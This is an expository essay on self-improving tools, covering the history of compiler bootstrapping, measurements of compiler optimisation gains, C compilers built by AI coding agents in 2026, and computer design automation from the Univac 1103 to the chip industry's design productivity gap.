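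Knuth and Trabb Pardo call AUTOCODE the first real compiler. Alick Glennie of Britain's armaments research establishment wrote its 750 or so instructions for a computer in Manchester, in about three months of spare time. It translated algebraic formulas into machine instructions, and people were beginning to use it in September 1952. Herbert Bruderer, a historian of technology writing in Communications of the ACM, thinks that which compiler came first depends on how the term is defined. He credits Rutishauser with the first proposal for translating programs automatically and Hopper with the first programs for managing library routines.

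Neither A-0 nor AUTOCODE compiled itself. Sestoft's list of early bootstrapping includes a 1955 assembler called EASY-FOX and the compiler for NELIAC, a language that the US Navy Electronics Laboratory developed in 1958. By 1959 NELIAC had a compiler written in NELIAC, and its developers made the compiler compile itself to check that it worked correctly.

Timothy Hart and Michael Levin of MIT found an easier way to start when they wrote a compiler for Lisp in about 1961 or 1962. Lisp already had an interpreter, a program that carries out source code directly instead of translating it first. The interpreter could therefore run the compiler, slowly, while the compiler translated its own source code into machine instructions. Hart and Levin wrote that theirs was the first compiler to compile itself "by being executed interpretively".

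Olsen's *The First Lisp Compiler* explains that the compiler, actually the second for Lisp but the earliest to survive, took a list of function names and replaced each function's interpreted definition with machine code. As it worked through its own functions, more and more of it could run at full speed. Hart and Levin expected compiled code to run about 40 times as fast as interpreted code, a difference Olsen attributes largely to a slow interpreter. A slow interpreter is still enough to start the process, because the compiler has to run on it only once.

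| Compiler | Date | Claim to be first |
|---|---|---|
| Böhm's compiler | 1951 | Its author defined it in its own language, but nobody ran it |
| Hopper's A-0 | Spring 1952 | It ran, and its makers called it a compiler, though it mainly assembled library routines |
| Glennie's AUTOCODE | September 1952 | It translated formulas, and programmers used it |
| NELIAC | 1958–59 | It was an early working compiler that compiled itself |
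| Hart and Levin's Lisp compiler | About 1962 | It compiled itself by running on an interpreter |

### Seeds that programmers threw away

Most compiler writers had no interpreter to start from, but they could translate a compiler by hand. Dewey Val Schorre did this for META II, a small 1962 language for writing compilers. Schorre wrote META II's compiler in META II, translated it by hand into instructions for a simple machine, and ran the result on the original source code. This produced a new compiler that differed slightly from the hand translation, because Schorre had left out one redundant instruction when translating. When the new compiler compiled the same source code, it reproduced itself exactly.

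*META II* describes how Long rebuilt the system of the same name over a weekend in 2012. Long wrote a temporary translator in Python instead of translating by hand, and used it to produce one version of META II that generated Python and another that generated Schorre's original instructions. Each version could compile itself and the other, and the results agreed in every combination. Long advises programmers to do the early work quickly and roughly, since they will throw it away as soon as the better system runs.

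According to Kelly, in *Bootstrapping compilers*, a set of lecture slides from Imperial College London, Dennis Ritchie wrote the first C compiler by hand in assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions. That compiler then compiled the second, which was written in C. Long traces C further back, to a text-processing program of only 250 machine instructions that Christopher Strachey wrote. Martin Richards used it to get a language called BCPL running, and BCPL later inspired Ken Thompson to create B, which led to C. Kelly's account resembles the Talmud's tongs, which a smith makes once in a mould, while Long's is closer to Spinoza's hammer.

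### One bootstrap in three stages

Compiler writers track these steps with T-diagrams. They draw a compiler as a letter T, with the language it reads on the left arm, the language it produces on the right arm, and the language it is written in at the foot. Compiling a compiler changes only the foot. The second C compiler, for example, had C on the left, the machine code of a PDP-11 computer on the right, and C at the foot. After the first compiler translated it, the foot was PDP-11 machine code, so the computer could run it.

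A careful bootstrap does this three times. Suppose programmers have an old compiler that runs and have written source code for a new one.

| Stage | Which compiler does the work | What it translates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The old compiler | The new source code | A new compiler, in machine code of the kind the old compiler generates |
| 2 | The stage 1 compiler | The same source code | A new compiler, in machine code of the kind the new compiler generates |
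| 3 | The stage 2 compiler | The same source code | A file that should be identical to stage 2 |

To see why the last two must match, let S be the source code and A₀ the old compiler, and write A(S) for the file that compiler A produces from S:

A₁ = A₀(S), A₂ = A₁(S), A₃ = A₂(S)

A₁ and A₂ usually differ as files because different compilers generated them, and one may be much faster than the other. But both are translations of S, so they should give the same output for the same input. When each compiles S, A₁ produces A₂ and A₂ produces A₃, so A₂ and A₃ should be identical, byte for byte. This assumes that the compiler doesn't add anything that changes between runs, such as the time of day.

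If the files differ, something is wrong. The old compiler may have mistranslated part of S, for instance. If they match, the compiler may still have faults, because the test covers only the features that its own source code uses. If that code never uses division, the test won't show whether the compiler translates division correctly.

Rust's programmers follow the same procedure with each new version. According to the rustc-dev-guide, their build program downloads the current beta release of the compiler and uses it to translate the new source code. Anyone who wanted to start again from the abandoned OCaml version would have to build a long series of Rust compilers, each with the one before it.

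Programmers can move a compiler to a new type of processor without making a new seed by hand. Kelly's example is a C++ compiler that runs on x86 processors and has to move to RISC-V, a newer design. Programmers rewrite the part that generates instructions so that it generates RISC-V code, then translate the result with the existing compiler. This gives them a cross-compiler, which runs on x86 but produces programs for RISC-V. When the cross-compiler translates its own source code, the output is a compiler that runs on RISC-V. By repeating this for each new processor, programmers can keep a line of compilers going long after the original machine is gone.

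### Why recompiling gives a one-off gain

Suppose the new compiler has an optimiser, which makes the programs it compiles run faster, and the old compiler has none. *On Proebsting's Law* (Scott, 2001) reports that GCC, a widely used C compiler, ran 2.8 times faster when another compiler had optimised it. At that ratio, if the stage 1 compiler takes 280 seconds to translate the source code, the stage 2 compiler takes 100. Stage 3 and every later stage would also take 100 seconds, because they are the same file as stage 2.

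In Yudkowsky's example, an optimising compiler that compiles itself gets faster only once. The optimiser's rules are in the source code, which compiling doesn't change, so the compiler can generate better code only if someone adds a new rule.

A faster compiler might still help its programmers write that rule sooner. If they rebuild the compiler ten times in an eight-hour day and can do nothing useful while they wait, they lose about 47 minutes at 280 seconds a build and about 17 minutes at 100 seconds. The half-hour they save lets them do about 7% more work. Amdahl's law limits the gain here too, because programmers spend most of the day thinking, writing and testing, so even an instant compiler would save only another 17 minutes.

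### How fast compilers improved

In 1998 the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting proposed a law modelled on Moore's law, the observation that the capacity of chips doubles about every two years. Proebsting's law is that better compilers double the speed of typical programs every 18 years. He assumed that optimisation makes a program about four times as fast, which is two doublings, and that researchers had been working on it for about 36 years.

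Proebsting suggested that readers check the fourfold figure by running their favourite programs with optimisation turned on and off. Scott did this with two standard sets of test programs on a 600 MHz workstation. One set contained everyday programs that work mainly with whole numbers, such as a Go player, a file compressor and GCC, and the other contained scientific programs full of decimal arithmetic. Scott took the optimised speeds from the manufacturer's own results, assuming it had chosen the best settings, and measured the unoptimised speeds directly.

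Optimisation made the everyday programs 3.3 times as fast on average (range 2.4 to 5.0) and the scientific programs 8.1 times as fast (range 3.5 to 17.3). Scott dated compiler research from 1955 and calculated that it had made everyday programs about 2.8% faster a year and scientific ones 4.9%, when hardware was getting about 60% faster a year.

The test has weaknesses, some of which Scott points out. With optimisation off, the compiler for the everyday programs still made some simple improvements to its output, so the test probably understates the progress since 1955. For the scientific programs, Scott took the unoptimised speeds from GNU's free Fortran compiler. The manufacturer probably used its own compiler for the optimised speeds, so part of the 8.1 may come from differences between the two compilers. Because the test turns one modern compiler's optimiser on and off, it measures the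 total gain and can't show whether progress was speeding up or slowing down.

In the blog post *On Proebsting's Law*, which has the same title as Scott's paper, Kapoulkine (2022) directly compared a 2010 version of LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components, with a 2020 version. Kapoulkine used each to compile 8,500 lines of code for processing 3D models, then timed the algorithms on the same computer. Proebsting's law predicted a speed-up of about 1.5 times over the decade. Most of the code ran only 10 to 20% faster, and a couple of algorithms ran up to 5% slower. Kapoulkine suggested, not very seriously, changing the law's 18 years to 50 and adding that the interval keeps growing.

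With optimisation on, the newer LLVM also took about 2.2 times as long to compile the code. Good compilers had presumably built both versions, so this slowdown remained after any speed LLVM had gained from being better compiled. If so, recompiling LLVM sped it up much less than the extra work its programmers gave it slowed it down. They accepted slower compiling in exchange for faster programs, which is reasonable for users but makes the programmers wait longer for each build.

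A test of another language, Racket, gave a very different result. *Racket performance improvement over 17 years* (2021), a short report, timed one program that draws the Mandelbrot fractal on versions of Racket from 2004 and 2021. The same code took 18.6 seconds on the old version and 1.2 seconds on the new one. A version of the program that used features added since 2004 took about a quarter of a second, and one that also ran on several processor cores took an eighth of a second.

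| Test | Period | Speed-up | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott, everyday programs | 1955–2000 | 3.3 times | About 26 years |
| Scott, scientific programs | 1955–2000 | 8.1 times | About 15 years |
| Kapoulkine, 3D model code | 2010–2020 | 1.1 to 1.2 times | About 40 to 75 years |
| Racket, unchanged program | 2004–2021 | 15.7 times | 4.3 years |
| Racket, program using new features | 2004–2021 | 72 times | 2.7 years |
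| Racket, new features and several cores | 2004–2021 | 148.6 times | 2.4 years |

One fractal program is weak evidence about a whole language. The Racket result is still plausible, because Racket in 2004 had much more room to improve than LLVM in 2010. Kapoulkine had also tuned the 3D code by hand, which left less for a compiler to improve. Racket's developers got much of their gain by rebuilding the system around Chez Scheme, an existing compiler for a related language. Replacing a slow method gives a large gain once, as it did when Hart and Levin moved Lisp from an interpreter to a compiler. Racket's better method also came from outside the project, much as Maudslay's screws improved after Troughton examined them with microscopes made for astronomy.

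### What programmers gained

Proebsting took the law as a reason to stop concentrating on optimisation, and suggested that making programmers more productive might be a better goal. Another researcher, Bill Pugh, replied that nobody would give up a speed-up of 3.3 times. He also argued that optimisation and productivity go together, because a convenient programming style is practical only if the compiler turns it into efficient code. The Racket report makes a similar point, that compiler work mostly lets people write new kinds of code that run fast, and does less for code from 20 years ago.

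Compilers began as a way to save programmers' effort. In a 1953 lecture, Glennie said that programming was the main difficulty in using computers, and that ordinary mathematical notation would be easier to read and check. AUTOCODE's programs took about 10% more space than handwritten ones, which Glennie thought acceptable. Other programmers were not convinced. Stanley Gill, another early British programmer, answered that it was already fairly easy to write an addition as five machine instructions. Knuth and Trabb Pardo think Gill was right at the time, since programmers then spent most of their effort on scaling numbers, fitting programs into tiny memories and coping with unreliable machines.

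As machines improved, easier notation mattered more. By 1954 J. Halcombe Laning and Niel Zierler had a system at MIT that accepted formulas much as a mathematician would write them. It ran slowly, but its manual was the first written for complete novices.

Compiler writers share this gain because they are programmers too. META II's compiler takes 30 lines in its own language, while Long's version of the same compiler takes 211 lines of machine instructions. Someone who wants to change the compiler therefore has about a seventh as many lines to read and edit in META II's language, though Long didn't measure how many hours anyone saved.

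Better languages therefore give compilers a second way to feed back into their own development, and it probably matters more than faster compiling. The gain still comes in steps, because someone has to design each better language. Moving from machine instructions to META II makes the compiler seven times shorter, but recompiling it doesn't shorten it further. A compiler for the current language helps more with building the next one than with thinking of it.

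### What a compiler inherits

A compiler can contain information that is not in its source code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. C programmers write a backslash and the letter n to mean a new line, which the computer stores as a number. In the compiler's own source code, the rule for this can define backslash-n as backslash-n, without giving the number. The older compiler that translates the rule already contains the number and puts it in the new compiler. Somebody typed the number into an early version, and each later compiler has got it from the one that compiled it.

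A flaw can spread in the same way. Thompson described a compiler that someone has altered so that it adds unwanted code when it compiles a particular program, and adds the alteration itself when it compiles a new version of the compiler. That person can then delete the alteration from the source code. People who read the source code will find nothing wrong, but if they compile it with the altered compiler, they will get another altered compiler. A three-stage build won't reveal the problem, because stages 2 and 3 both contain the flaw and so match.

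To catch an inherited flaw, programmers need something that the suspect compiler did not help make, much as Whitworth needed a third plate. The most thorough approach is to start again from a seed program small enough for a person to check.

Bootstrappable Builds, a project that promotes this approach, compares compilers to yoghurt, because the recipe for each begins with some of the finished product. Most people who build a compiler first download a ready-made one, whose contents they can't easily check. The project aims to rely on as few of these ready-made programs as possible. GNU Guix, which distributes free software, announced in 2023 that it could build its collection from a 357-byte seed program. That program only turns typed digits into bytes, but this is enough to make a slightly better translator, then an assembler, a simple C compiler and eventually GCC. A patient reader can check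 357 bytes, but anyone who runs the program still has to trust the processor and the operating system.

### Compilers written by AI agents

In 2026 several people used coding agents to build whole compilers. These agents are AI systems that write, run and correct programs largely on their own. The best-known result is a C compiler that 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude wrote in two weeks early that year, for just under $20,000. Nicholas Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the 100,000-line compiler could compile Linux, the operating system kernel, for three types of processor. Huang, Liang and colleagues later had agents write a C compiler of about 220,000 lines for $44, as they report in *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026). They used a much cheaper model and didn't report compiling Linux, so the two costs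 aren't directly comparable.

Both compilers are written in Rust, so neither can compile itself. Two other projects completed a bootstrap. In *TinyMonOS*, Monperrus (2026) had one Claude agent write a small operating system and then the tools to build it: a C compiler, an assembler (which turns assembly code into machine code) and a linker (which joins the pieces into one program). *Djinnlang* (2026) describes a language in which a programmer writes an exact specification, and an AI model inside the compiler writes the code and a proof that the code meets the specification.

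| Project | Compiler written in | Existing tools it relied on | How the makers checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini | Rust | The Rust compiler; GCC for assembling, linking and part of Linux's start-up code | GCC's "torture tests", other test suites, large programs, comparison with GCC |
| Huang and colleagues | Rust | The Rust compiler and standard linkers | Two existing test suites, real programs, random programs also compiled with Clang |
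| Monperrus | C | GCC, once, as the seed | 16 small programs, starting the operating system, comparison with existing tools, a match between stages 2 and 3 |
| *Djinnlang* | Djinnlang, with some Dafny and C# | A throwaway translator in Python, which an AI model wrote | Machine-checked proofs, and reproducing its own output byte for byte |

The agents that wrote the C compilers all relied on older compilers to detect errors. Carlini's agents at first got stuck on Linux because they all hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling a random selection of Linux's files with GCC and only the rest with the new compiler. If the result worked, the file that the new compiler mishandled was among those GCC had compiled. If it failed, swapping more files over to GCC narrowed the search. The agents could then fix different bugs at the same time.

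Huang and colleagues tested the agents' compiler on 100 randomly generated programs and compared the results with those from Clang, LLVM's C compiler. The agents' compiler handled 61 programs correctly at first and 93 after repairs. The other seven ran out of time under both compilers. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar task in its test for coding agents. The agents have to write a C compiler in Rust, which 896 tests compare with GCC. They may use GCC itself only for assembling and linking.

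In building the system, Monperrus's agent used GCC only to compile stage 1. Stages 2 and 3 matched byte for byte. Reaching that match took the agent about six hours, compared with 35 minutes for the first version of the operating system. The agent found and fixed 113 defects in the system. Of the 113, 91 were in the compiler, assembler and linker, and 45 of the 113 produced no error message.

One of these silent defects was in the assembler, which mistranslated a multiplication that programs used to find their place in a list of data. Programs wrote data to the wrong place and then read it back from the same wrong place, so the two errors cancelled out. The agent noticed only when a program had to read a list that Linux had written. Monperrus concludes that, whenever possible, code should be checked against something the agent didn't write.

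None of this has yet made compilers generate faster programs. Even with all its optimisations on, Carlini's compiler produced slower code than GCC with all optimisations off. Jones (2026), in *An LLM generated C compiler*, tested it independently and found that it handled correct programs well but was very poor at spotting errors. At least one of its optimisations was implemented but did nothing.

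Agents could add more to the loop by writing new optimisations for compilers that people already use, which recompiling can't do. *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026) describes testing this on LLVM. Agents wrote rules for replacing short sequences of instructions with more efficient ones, and the researchers compared these with rules that human programmers had written for the same cases. Nearly all of the agents' code compiled, but LLVM's ordinary tests were an unreliable measure of its quality. Some tests rejected valid optimisations because the output wasn't in the exact form they required, and others accepted changes that made code worse in cases they didn't cover.

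## Computers used to design computers, 1955 to 2020

Unlike a new compiler, which is a file, a new computer has to be built in a factory. Engineers must first decide how its thousands or millions of parts will connect. Much of that work is calculation and record-keeping, which computers do well, and engineers have used computers for it since the mid-1950s. This practice, called design automation, uses programs to check, simulate, lay out or generate electronic designs. Computing is a good place to look for a tool that speeds up its own field, because both the computers and the design programs improved greatly.

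### Designing a computer on the Univac 1103

Engineers designed the first computers, the seed tools in this line, by hand. At Remington Rand's laboratory in St Paul, Minnesota, engineers used one early machine, the Univac 1103, to help design later ones. Seymour Cray and Kisch, who worked there, described the method in *A Progress Report on Computer Applications in Computer Design*. They presented the paper in San Francisco in February 1956, according to the list of papers in dblp's *AIEE-IRE Computer Conference (Western) 1956*, although a 2009 reprint dates it to about 1954.

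The new computers consisted of small packages called magnetic switches. Each switch combined its incoming signals by "and", "or" and "not" rules and could store one bit. An average system had several hundred to several thousand switches, and the designer described each one with an equation that named the signals feeding it.

In the first phase, the designer decided how the machine would work and wrote the equations, which took weeks or months. The 1103 then checked them for typing errors, and then for equations that broke the electrical rules, for example by combining signals that arrived at different times. It also counted how many other switches each switch fed, since each could drive only a limited number. The computer usually needed several hours for these checks. Cray and Kisch estimated that they would take several weeks by hand for several thousand equations, and thought a designer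 checking by hand was hardly more likely to find every mistake than to have made none in the first place.

In the second phase, the designer tried out the machine before anyone built it. The designer drew the planned control panel on squared paper, marked the buttons to press (to multiply two numbers, for instance) and typed the pattern onto paper tape as a set of 1s. The 1103 solved all the equations once for each tick of the new machine's clock and punched another tape. An electric typewriter turned this into a picture of the panel, with a 1 for each light that was on and a 0 for each that was off. If the lights showed a wrong answer, the designer could usually find the faulty equation quickly from the printout. The designer could also run simple programs on the simulated machine by adding equations to stand in for a little memory.

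The third phase was placing and wiring the parts. A standard chassis held up to 180 switches, so a machine with 2,000 needed 12 chassis. A careless arrangement would have required too many cables between them. The 1103 computed the arrangement, then took a few hours to print several hundred pages of wiring instructions that gave the length and colour of each wire.

Cray and Kisch had not seriously tried to automate the original logical design, which took as much effort as before. They chose to automate the other jobs because these probably made up most of the work. If those jobs were two-thirds of the work, for example, then by Amdahl's law even doing them instantly would have made the whole design only three times as fast. The saving still let designers work out several designs in full and compare the parts and running times before choosing one.

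Few other engineers could copy the method at first, because they had no computer to use. In *Evolution of Mechanized Design, Automated Design, Computer-Aided Design*, a history by veterans of the company, Vraa (2009) asks which came first, the chicken or the egg. Cray's group got both computers and money from classified government contracts. Computer time stayed scarce for years. Design staff at the same company later had to share their division's only Univac 1108 with its financial controller, whose work had priority. In Electronic Design's *From CAD To CAE To EDA, Design Tools Have Wrestled With Complexity* (2002), Wally Rhines recalls that engineers at Texas Instruments, where he worked, got no work done on the mainframe in the last two weeks of each quarter because the finance staff were using it to close the accounts.

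### IBM's design programs, 1958 to 1981

IBM's design automation began in 1958, when two employees developed a system that used a computer to track changes to engineering drawings. Engineers had been correcting the drawings of IBM's 700-series computers by hand, and the drawings became hard to keep accurate as the machines grew more complex. Case, Correia and colleagues, who tell this history in *Design Automation in IBM* (1981), write that the system showed how the previous generation of computers could help with current designs. IBM then built a full set of design programs for its first transistorised machines, and a new set for each of the next two generations of hardware.

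| Large computer | Logic circuits in it | Computers that ran the design programs for its generation |
|---|---|---|
| 7094 II | 9,000 | IBM 704 and 705 |
| 3033 | 90,000 | IBM 7094 and System/360 |
| 3081 | 460,000 | IBM System/370 |

Engineers used the vacuum-tube 704 and 705 to help design transistorised machines such as the 7094, then used those machines to help design the next generation. This is a clear example of an improvement loop, and over two turns of the loop the number of circuits in a large computer rose about 50-fold.

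The table can't show how much of that rise came from the design programs. For most of the period the programs followed the hardware. Case and colleagues call the rapid change in circuits and packaging the main influence on how the programs developed. Early programs contained the details of one kind of circuit board, so each new kind required new programs. Programmers sometimes had to predict how well a wiring method would work before they had written it. The programs were also worse than people at some tasks. IBM needed several years to get a computer to draw circuit diagrams as neatly as a draftsman, and it let engineers override the programs' wiring.

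Design programs became more important when IBM began to put hundreds of circuits on one chip. On the older circuit boards, the wiring program completed 80 to 100% of the connections, and workers could add the missing ones as loose yellow wires. Nobody can add a wire to a finished chip, repair it or probe inside it. Case and colleagues therefore wrote of the "gating influence" of design automation, meaning that progress in the design programs now partly determined how much of a chip's potential density and speed designers could use. By about 1980, IBM's programs could place and wire a chip in one to two hours on a large System/370. On more than 90% of chips, they completed 96% of the connections, and designers finished the rest at a screen.

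Testing shows the change even more clearly. A circuit with n inputs and m storage elements, each holding a 0 or a 1, has this many combinations to test:

2ⁿ⁺ᵐ

A circuit with 20 inputs and 30 storage elements has about 10¹⁵ combinations of input and stored values, and testing them all at a million a second would take 36 years. IBM used programs to look for a small set of tests that would catch most faults. The programs worked much better on circuits without storage elements, and by 1969 they were missing their targets on the most complex circuit cards. Edward Eichelberger of IBM proposed changing the chips. Designers would link the storage elements into a chain that a tester could load and read through the chip's pins, so that the programs had to deal only with the simpler circuits between the storage elements. This became IBM's preferred method, and hardware designers were now following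 rules meant to make the design programs work.

Case and colleagues built these programs, so they had a reason to stress how much depended on the programs. One of their own examples also limits the claim, because it shows that skilled people could still pack a chip more tightly than the programs could. In 1973 IBM engineers laid out a two-chip microprocessor with individually tuned circuits, and fitted about four times as much onto it as IBM's more standardised layout allowed with the same manufacturing technology. The work took so many rounds of adjustment that IBM couldn't use the approach widely.

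### Simulation, automatic layout and logic synthesis

Later chip design relied mainly on three kinds of program, the first of which was simulators. SPICE, which the University of California, Berkeley, released in 1972, calculates the voltages and currents in a circuit so that an engineer can find out whether it will work before anyone makes it. SPICE was too slow for large digital circuits, so engineers turned to logic simulators, which treat every signal as a 0 or a 1. Faster computers let engineers test more cases in the same time. At its peak, Texas Instruments kept one of IBM's largest mainframes busy with chip simulations alone.

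Automatic layout programs place a chip's parts and route the wires between them. In the early 1970s, draftsmen drew layouts by hand and cut the patterns out of red plastic film. By the mid-1990s, chips were too complex to lay out this way. In Spencer and Seitz's *Engines of Progress* (1997), the chip designer Charles Seitz showed an audience a page-sized plot of a square of chip a quarter of a millimetre wide, and said the whole chip would take 6,400 such pages. Layout also gets harder faster than chips grow, because IBM's researchers found that the average wire gets longer as the number of circuits on a chip increases, so each circuit needs more wiring.

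Logic synthesis automated part of what Cray and Kisch had left to people. An engineer still decides what the circuit should do at each tick of the clock, and writes this down in a language much like a programming language. The synthesis program then turns the description into gates, the small circuits that carry out "and", "or" and "not". IBM worked on such programs in the early 1980s, and the software company Synopsys had a commercial one by 1986. Synthesis helps chip designers in roughly the way a compiler helps programmers, partly by letting them describe a large design in much less text.

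Design automation began with drawing the finished pattern and gradually moved back towards the original idea. Raul Camposano of Synopsys explains in Electronic Design's history that the pattern came first because it contains the largest number of separate objects. Programmers automated the most repetitive work first, which left people with the work that is hardest to speed up.

### The design productivity gap

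By the mid-1990s the chip industry feared that factories would soon be able to make more transistors than engineers had time to use. William Spencer, who ran SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers, wrote in his half of Spencer and Seitz that chip complexity was growing by roughly 60% a year and designers' productivity by about 20%. He presented this as the consensus of a group of experts, and expected design costs and team sizes to become major barriers by the end of the century.

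Later accounts give slightly different numbers. Komatsu and Nomura (2005), in *R&D Trends of LSI Design Technology*, written for a Japanese government institute, give 58% and 21%. People often attribute these figures to SEMATECH, but Komatsu and Nomura credit the industry's technology roadmap. They add that productivity grew by only 21% despite design automation and faster computers, so that figure already includes any help from the tools. Foster (2013), in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, attributes 40% and 20% to SEMATECH.

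These differences matter because the gap compounds. If c is the yearly growth in what a chip can hold and d the yearly growth in what one engineer can design, the number of engineers needed to fill a chip in a fixed time grows each year by a factor of:

(1 + c) / (1 + d)

| Account | Chip complexity | Design productivity | Engineers needed after ten years for each one at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
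| Spencer and Seitz | 60% a year | 20% a year | 18 |
| Komatsu and Nomura | 58% | 21% | 14 |
| Foster | 40% | 20% | 5 |

The first of the two growth rates seems to be Moore's law restated as a yearly percentage. Doubling every two years is growth of 41% a year, and doubling every 18 months, or quadrupling every three years, is 58%. According to the economist Kenneth Flamm, memory chips quadrupled in capacity about every three years from the mid-1970s. But a memory chip repeats one small cell millions of times, so it takes little design work for its size. Comparing memory growth with the productivity of logic designers therefore makes the gap look wider than it was.

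The productivity figures are also less reliable than they look. Harry Foster, who worked for companies that sell design software, gave a talk called *If this stuff is so great, then why isn't everybody doing it?* in which he assumed that design capacity grew by 41% a year, about twice the usual figure.

### What the industry thought its design tools were worth

The best-known estimate of what design tools contributed comes from the chip industry's shared forecast, the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Design* (2001). It put the cost of designing a chip for a handheld organiser in 2001 at about $15 million, compared with $342 million without the improvements in design methods since 1993.

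The group started with a figure from the market research firm Gartner/Dataquest, which said a designer in 1990 could complete 4,000 gates a year. The group then added an increase for each of five improvements.

| Year | Improvement | Gates per designer per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Starting point | 4,000 |
| 1993 | Placement and wiring programs used in-house | 5,550 |
| 1995 | "Tall, thin" engineers, who take a design through all its stages | 9,090 |
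| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks from earlier designs | 40,000 |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks | 56,000 |
| 2001 | A joined-up set of programs from synthesis to layout | 91,000 |

At 91,000 gates per designer per year, the 3-million-gate chip would take 33 designers one year, and at 4,000 it would take 750. The group assumed that pay, overheads and software cost about $460,000 per designer in 2001, which puts the total at roughly $15 million for 33 designers and $345 million for 750. The second total is close to the published figure. The two totals differ by a factor of 23 because the productivity figures do, so they are not separate evidence that the table is right.

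Much of the gain in the table came from reusing blocks, not from better software. Reuse raised productivity about sixfold, while the other three improvements together raised it less than fourfold. With only those three, the chip would have cost about $93 million. Reuse does depend on software that can connect and check old blocks, so the two are hard to separate, but reuse saves work mainly because somebody has already designed the block. The "tall, thin" engineer is also at least partly a way of organising people rather than a software improvement.

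The increases look more like judgements than measurements. The gain from placement and wiring programs is 38.9%, the same as from reusing large blocks, and the gain from tall, thin engineers is 63.6%, the same as from joined-up software. The roadmap also mentions a Japanese estimate of productivity in 1999 six to twelve times higher than its own.

No one actually saved $342 million, because no company would have hired 750 engineers for a handheld organiser. It would have made a simpler chip or put more of the functions into software, and ITRS itself warns that expensive design leads to less valuable chips. The estimate also keeps designers at their 1990 productivity for eleven years, which assumes that they would have learned nothing and found no other way to work faster.

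The people who made the estimate were open about wanting to show that design tools were valuable. Kahng, one of the design group's leaders, explains in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* (2013) that the group's work often included "advocacy" for design automation. Sales of design software and funding for research on it had stagnated, and the cost model was meant to quantify the benefits of both. By then the model's comparison for a 2011 chip was $25.7 million against $7,708 million, a ratio of 300.

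Gate and transistor counts also do not reflect how hard a chip is to design, as the vendor Numetrics points out. An analogue circuit, for instance, takes more work than a digital one of the same size. Foster (2017), in *Trends in Functional Verification*, reported that design productivity had grown by five orders of magnitude since 1985, using counts of the transistors that factories produced and of engineers' software licences. That measure rises when a factory makes more copies of an old chip, which takes no new design work.

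Even with these generous assumptions, designers did not keep up with Moore's law. Their output rose from 4,000 to 91,000 gates in eleven years, a gain of about 33% a year, well above the 21% used in the usual account of the gap. If chip capacity doubled every two years, it grew 45-fold while designers' productivity grew 23-fold, so filling a chip would still have taken twice as many engineers in 2001 as in 1990.

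### Whether anyone felt the gap

In 2013 Foster argued that the industry "never felt the effects" of the gap, and used a large survey of chip projects from the previous year to explain why. In *Out of the Verification Crisis* (2021), he attributed this mainly to continued improvements in design automation and the growth of a market in ready-made blocks, which let a company buy a processor or a memory controller and design only the parts that made its chip different. The Computer History Museum's *1966*, a page on early design software, also concludes that better programs let productivity keep pace with complexity.

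Foster is probably right that no general crisis occurred, since chipmakers went on releasing larger chips. But companies may have avoided one partly by changing what they designed. In a separate part of the 2001 roadmap, ITRS modelled a chip of constant size and compared how much of it would hold new logic, reused logic and memory if design productivity grew by only 42% with each generation of manufacturing technology. Productivity would have to double with each generation for designers to remain free to choose the mix. A chip full of memory and reused logic still contains as many transistors as Moore's law predicts, so a shortage of design effort wouldn't show up in the transistor count.

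Kahng and Koushanfar's *Evolving EDA Beyond its E-Roots*, a survey of electronic design automation published around 2015, reports a gap between the transistor density that factories could provide and the density of leading products. Each new manufacturing generation doubled the number of transistors that could fit in a given area, but the density of leading products grew by a factor of only 1.6. After five generations at those rates, a chip would have about a third of the density the factory could provide. The survey calls this a gap in design technology, though physical limits such as heat may explain part of it.

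Work also shifted to verification, which means checking that a design does what its makers intended. By 2001, microprocessor projects had twice as many verification engineers as designers. Designing and verifying a chip took months or years, whereas manufacturing one took weeks. Foster thinks verification is the more serious problem because the effort it takes grows much faster than the size of the chip, and he doubts that the methods that closed the first gap will close this one. He worked for a company that sells verification software when he wrote this in 2021, but the roadmap group had made the same complaint twenty years earlier. The complaint is also plausible given the arithmetic of testing at IBM, since each storage element a designer adds doubles the number of states the circuit can be in.

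Checking was the first bottleneck in computer design, and Cray and Kisch used a computer to speed it up. Engineers used the time saved to design larger machines, and half a century later checking was the bottleneck again.

### Moore's law and the number of researchers

Moore's law is the best record of what all this work achieved, although it has had several versions. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on the chips with the lowest cost per component was doubling every year, and expected this to continue for ten years. In 1975 he changed the interval to about two years. The popular 18-month version came later. The two-year version fits microprocessors well. Intel's first, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and doubling every two years would give 9.4 million by 1995. Spencer gives 10 million for a typical chip of that year.

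In 1975 Moore attributed more of the increase to clever design, which fit more parts into the same space, than to either bigger chips or finer lines, but he thought little room was left for further gains from design. After that, progress depended mainly on printing smaller features. Flamm calls the equipment that prints patterns on chips the "pacing technology", and a new generation of it arrived about every three years until the mid-1990s. Design programs could help engineers use the extra transistors, but they could speed up the arrival of new printing equipment only indirectly.

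Density is also only one measure of a computer, and processor speed rose much less steadily. In 2001 the roadmap group expected clock speeds to rise by 17% a year. It cut this forecast to 8% in 2007 because faster chips were using too much power, and by 2013 Kahng thought 4% was likely.

The industry's steady pace took more and more people to maintain. The economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They added up the research spending of chipmakers and their equipment suppliers and divided it by the average wage of highly skilled workers, to get an effective number of researchers. Between 1971 and 2014 that number rose 18 times, while the density of chips went on doubling about every two years. They define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers:

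research productivity = growth rate of chip density / effective number of researchers

The number of researchers grew 18-fold while the growth rate stayed about the same, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level, a decline of about 7% a year. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers, a team the size of the 1971 workforce would have needed 36 years to achieve the doubling that took the industry two years around 2014.

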